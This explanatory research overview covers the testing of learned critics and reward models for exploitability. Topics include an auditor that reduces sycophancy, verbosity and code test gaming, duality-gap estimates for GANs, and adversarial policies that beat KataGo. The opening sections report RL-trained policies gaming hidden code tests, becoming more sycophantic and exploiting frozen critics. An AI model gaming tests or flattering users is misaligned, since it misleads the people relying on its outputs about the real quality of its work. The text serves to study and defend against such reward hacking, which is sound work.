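The auditor nearly eliminated the increase in sycophancy and length. It also reduced code gaming by two thirds, but the new policy still gamed the tests almost five times as often as it had before reinforcement learning. Its solutions passed hidden tests slightly more often than those of the policy trained with the ordinary reward model, which suggests that it hadn't just switched to an exploit that Beigi and colleagues weren't measuring.

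This does test a co-trained critic after freezing, because the new policy could get more reward by fooling the auditor. But the test was limited. Beigi and colleagues expected the new policy to put less pressure on the auditor than the original adversary had, and a KL penalty again kept the policy close to its starting point.

Exploitation also spread from one task to another. An adversary trained only on code gaming became more sycophantic, although it got no reward for sycophancy. Its sycophancy rate rose from 36.2 to 58.7 percent. The auditors' skills carried over less evenly. An auditor trained on sycophancy was also good at detecting excessive length, but auditors trained on either sycophancy or length did only slightly better than chance at detecting code gaming.

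### Does co-training remove exploits or move them?

The case for co-training is strongest when we judge the policy. In the direct comparisons by Chi and colleagues and Hong and colleagues, training against a frozen critic led to obvious exploitation, while training against an updated one did not. BigGAN's generator collapsed as soon as its discriminator was frozen. Co-training also improved results on measures other than the critics' own scores. Human judges usually preferred Chi and colleagues' co-trained policies to the alternatives, and Hong and colleagues' co-trained policies solved more problems.

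The evidence that co-training shifts exploitation to other weaknesses is weaker, because none of these studies tracked one exploit disappearing and another replacing it. The sudden drops in accuracy that Ma and colleagues observed suggest that a discriminator can stop detecting faults it used to catch. In some of Fanconi and colleagues' runs, reward rose but accuracy did not, which shows that a policy can exploit a critic that is still learning. Tamber and colleagues studied hardening rather than co-training, but their results also show that correcting one weakness can leave others open.

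Both views could be right, since co-training can protect the current policy even if the critic has many other errors. To find those errors, one can freeze the final critic and train a new policy to exploit it. Chi et al., Ma et al., Hong et al., Fanconi et al. and Wu et al. don't report this test in their main experiments.

There is reason to expect poor results from discriminators that compare a policy with a larger model. Like GAIL's discriminator, the best one gives every response the same score once the policy matches the larger model perfectly. A pool of earlier comparisons could help. Suppose the larger model and the final policy both ramble 1 percent of the time, while earlier policies rambled 10 percent of the time and supply half the discriminator's comparisons. The discriminator then learns from a mixture with 5.5 percent rambling, and its best score for a rambling response is about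 1.75 lower than for any other. A new policy trained against it would still be penalized for rambling. But Ma and colleagues keep only recent comparisons, so this protection would fade some time after the policy had stopped rambling.

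## Which tests reveal what a calm training curve hides?

In a best-response test, researchers freeze a trained player, such as a finished critic, train a new opponent against it, and measure how much better the new opponent does than the old one. In game theory, a best response is the strongest strategy against a fixed opponent. A training curve only records how the two current players do against each other, so it doesn't show how either would do against opponents that training never produced.

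### Matching pennies

Steady payoffs can hide a large weakness, as the game of matching pennies shows. Two players each show a coin, and the matcher wins 1 from the other player if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If both always show heads, the matcher wins 1 in every round, so a plot of the payoffs is a flat line. But the other player, who loses 1 each time, could win 1 by switching to tails, a gain of 2. If both instead choose heads or tails at random with equal probability, the payoffs jump between 1 and −1, yet neither player can raise their average by changing strategy.

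The duality gap adds up what the two players could gain. For a GAN with the objective V, which the discriminator raises and the generator lowers, it is

gap = max over D′ of V(D′, G) − min over G′ of V(D, G′)

Here D and G are the current networks, and D′ and G′ are any networks that could replace them. The gap is never negative, and it is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, suppose the matcher shows heads with probability p and the other player does so with probability q. The matcher's average payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), and the gap is |2p − 1| + |2q − 1|. If both show heads 60 percent of the time, the average payoff is 0.04, close to the equilibrium value of 0, but the gap is 0.4.

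The relevant measure of a critic's resistance to exploitation is how much a new generator could gain against it. A large gain doesn't prove that the critic is exploitable, because the new generator might simply be making better outputs, so someone still has to check them.

### Estimating the gap with a short search

Nobody can try every possible generator and discriminator, so in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018) estimate the gap. They copy the current networks, then train the copied discriminator against the fixed generator and the copied generator against the fixed discriminator. Each copy trains for a set number of steps, between 150 and 2,000 in their experiments. They use separate data for training the GAN, training the copies and measuring the gap, so that memorization doesn't distort the result.

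The estimate can reveal a failure that looks like success on a stability plot. Grnarova and colleagues trained a GAN on MNIST that settled on a single digit and kept producing it. The estimated gap was also flat, but it stayed above zero, presumably because a retrained discriminator could detect that the other nine digits were missing. On CIFAR-10, adding spectral normalization cut the estimated gap from 2.36 to 0.21 and the Fréchet Inception Distance from 28.65 to 22.25. Within the limits of a 150-step search, this is good evidence that spectral normalization brings the networks closer to equilibrium.

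Apart from sampling error, a limited search can only underestimate the gap. In a test on eight clusters of points, the estimate for one collapsed GAN rose from 10.02 with 500 search steps to 12.3 with 2,000. The ranking of the five GANs in that test stayed the same, so the estimate is useful for comparisons. Grnarova and colleagues compared it with an exhaustive search over generators only for one-dimensional data, and found a correlation of 0.81.

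A short search can miss a blind spot. In the extended Dirac-GAN with w = 0, v = 1 and the generator at 0, the critic's slope is zero, so a copied generator that follows the slope never moves, and the estimated gap is 0. But a generator that could reach 100 would gain 95. *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* describes a related limitation: the usual estimate cannot distinguish a Nash equilibrium from other points where training comes to rest. It proposes making small random changes to the networks before the search. These help if the generator is on a saddle, where any push in the right direction leads to a gain. In the Dirac-GAN example, the push would have to carry the generator past 5 to gain anything.

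Even a gap of zero doesn't guarantee that a frozen critic would train a good generator. Grnarova and colleagues took a GAN that had learned all eight clusters and trained a new generator against its fixed discriminator. The new generator collapsed instead of covering the clusters, yet the discriminator scored its outputs 0.489 on average, close to the ideal ½, and the estimated gap was only 0.002. The score doesn't reward variety, which is harmless for monitoring the original GAN, whose generator was fine, but matters to anyone who hopes to reuse the discriminator.

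### Training attackers against a Go program

The clearest large-scale best-response tests come from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. The network kept improving by playing against itself and imitating the stronger play of network and search combined. Self-play also gave a theoretical reason to expect robustness, because idealized versions of it provably converge to a Nash equilibrium.

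Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained attackers that started from random parameters. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. They first played older, weaker versions of KataGo, then the latest one, then the latest one with more and more search.

Training one attacker took 20.4 GPU-days (days of computation on one V100 graphics processor), or 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. After the team added a rule against premature passing, the same attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. But a second attacker, trained against the patched program, exploited a different weakness by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring.

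This cyclic attack won 97.3 percent of games against the unpatched KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the attacker averaged about 0.95, compared with 0 for evenly matched players. In the games KataGo lost, its estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

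The attackers were poor Go players and lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied their games and then won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and could beat it even after giving it a nine-stone head start. By contrast, the leading Korean player Shin Jin-seo needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo by 4.5 points in ordinary play in July 2026, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). A match against a strong opponent measures ordinary playing strength, which was a very poor guide to how KataGo would do against an opponent trained to beat it.

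### Do defences survive a new attacker?

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from cyclic positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others against newly trained attackers. For the second defence they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. For the third they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a network design that relates distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's did. These are the results, with Wang and colleagues' original attack for comparison:

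| Program attacked | Positions searched per move | Attacker's compute, relative to the program's | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 10% | 72% |
| KataGo with cyclic training, December 2023 | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo with cyclic training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo with cyclic training, May 2024 | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
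| KataGo with cyclic training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

Wang and colleagues put the original attacker's training compute at 14 percent of KataGo's. Tseng and colleagues give a lower percentage because they use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute. The transformer's percentage looks very large because that program trained for only 563 GPU-days, while the attacker's total includes 2,223 GPU-days of earlier training against KataGo. Adapting the attacker to the transformer took about 409 more GPU-days.

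The nine-round defence is the closest of the three to co-training. By the end, KataGo beat all eight earlier attackers it had trained against. Yet an attacker that had never played the intermediate versions won 81 percent of games at 512 positions per move, which is already a superhuman setting. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. A human can easily defend against them by capturing the small group inside the ring, but KataGo's defence against one variation often failed against the next.

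The defences still helped, because attacks needed more compute and were less reliable at high levels of search. Tseng and colleagues also suggested training against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a later test of that idea in a different two-player setting, where policies from two population methods, League and PSRO, were harder to exploit than one trained without an opponent. However, a fresh attacker eventually won more than half its games against every frozen policy in the comparison.

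KataGo has improved since these attacks. Its creator, David Wu, said in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that it now judges the vast majority of the problem positions correctly because it trains on many more of them. Wu still considers the research problem unsolved, since rings can combine with other features of a position in too many ways to cover by hand. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that KataGo has also released a stronger network based on transformers. The attack on Tseng and colleagues' transformer suggests that the design alone won't remove the weakness, but it doesn't show how vulnerable the new network is. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reported an anecdotal claim by the former world champion Ke Jie, who said on a livestream in August 2026 that people could now beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing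 chaotic moves.

### How a Go program differs from a critic

A Go program chooses moves, whereas a critic only scores what a generator produces. The attackers' reward was also the true result of each game under the rules, so they couldn't succeed just by getting a high estimate from KataGo's network. Go researchers can therefore tell whether an attack worked as soon as the game ends, while critic researchers need a separate measure of quality.

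KataGo can also correct some of its mistakes by searching longer, which most critics can't do because they score an output in a single pass. An attacker in Go has to reach the weak position through legal moves against an opponent that is trying to win, whereas a frozen critic does nothing to block the attack. The win rates in the table therefore don't predict how often anyone could exploit a reward model.

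KataGo's closest equivalent to a critic is the part of the network that estimates the chance of winning. It was trained alongside the policy whose moves it evaluated, and it gave confident but wrong estimates for positions that self-play rarely produced.

### What each test can establish

The tests in this table differ mainly in how hard they search for the critic's mistakes:

| Test | What a fail means | What a pass means |
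|---|---|---|
| Score held-out examples | The critic undervalues good outputs that it hasn't seen | It recognizes new good examples, but may overrate bad outputs |
| Attack with small changes | A slightly altered output gets a score it doesn't deserve | This attack found no such output within the distance allowed |
| Continue optimizing against the frozen critic | Ordinary training can exploit the critic | Training from this starting point didn't exploit it within this budget |
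| Train a fresh policy from a different start | The critic is exploitable, or gives too little guidance | It can train at least one new policy under these conditions |
| Compare scores with an independent measure of quality | Score and quality disagree on the outputs measured | They agree on those outputs |

Scoring held-out examples takes little compute, and r_v summarizes the result in a single number. This is a good test for memorization, but passing it is weak evidence that a critic can't be exploited. Hong and colleagues' reward model, for example, was accurate but still exploitable.

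Attacks that make small changes to an input, like those on image discriminators, search directly for a critic's mistakes. The tester has to confirm that the change didn't improve the output. Even if the critic fails, that doesn't show that a generator could produce the altered input.

One test is to freeze the critic and keep optimizing the generator against it, which removes the distance limit. BigGAN's discriminator failed this test immediately. But the existing generator starts from outputs the critic has just learned to score, and it may never move away from them.

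A new policy may behave differently from the one trained alongside the critic. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found that learned rewards can fail to train new policies from scratch, and that studies may miss this if they only evaluate the policy trained alongside the reward. How badly the new policies failed could depend on the design of the reward model and the behaviour it had learned from. If a new policy gets a high score for bad behaviour, it has exploited the critic. If it never gets a high score, it may have received too little guidance, or its learning algorithm may have failed. Training another policy on the true reward, where there is one, would rule out a faulty algorithm.

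The length of the test also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects imperfect rewards and then trains new policies on the corrected versions. In simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, the new policies were nearly optimal, but the glucose policy got worse when it trained for substantially longer than the policies used in the repair. The paper recommends training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. That is sensible when using the reward, but a test of that length would have missed the decline.

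The other tests depend on an independent measure of quality, although such a measure isn't itself a search. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) shows how much a perfect measure can add, using two small games in which a program can look up the result of perfect play. The researchers counted positions where the player to move should have lost but went on to win the self-play game. Each time, the opponent had made a mistake, and the network learned from a result that overrated the position. The self-play results alone could not have revealed these mistakes. Most tasks have no perfect measure, and a substitute can share the critic's errors, for example if both learned from the same human ratings.

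### When a search finds nothing

An attack is conclusive only if it succeeds, because a failed attack may have missed a weakness. In the nine-round experiment, the attackers from rounds five, six and eight did relatively badly against the versions of KataGo they trained against, as if the defence had begun to work. But the final attacker beat all three versions, even when they searched extensively. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

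The choice of attacker can matter just as much. Against the final version of KataGo at 4,096 positions per move, the attacker from the ninth round won 59 percent of games, while the new attacker that had done so well at 512 won only 4 percent. Testing with the new attacker alone would have made KataGo look nearly safe at this setting.

Repeating a search helps less than one might expect. If an attack succeeds from one random starting point in 100, there is about an 82 percent chance that 20 independent attempts will all fail. If the attack can't reach the weakness from any starting point, repeating it won't help. Enlarging the search can help much more, as it did in Tamber and colleagues' attack on a hardened search-engine model.

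Proving that no exploit exists requires a limit on what any opponent could gain. In matching pennies, checking two strategies is enough, because the payoff from any mixture of heads and tails lies between the payoffs from always showing heads and always showing tails. A Lipschitz constant gives a similar guarantee for a critic, but it is only useful for small changes to the critic's input. Checking every case is impractical in larger problems, since Go has about 10^172 positions and a language model can write far more texts than that.
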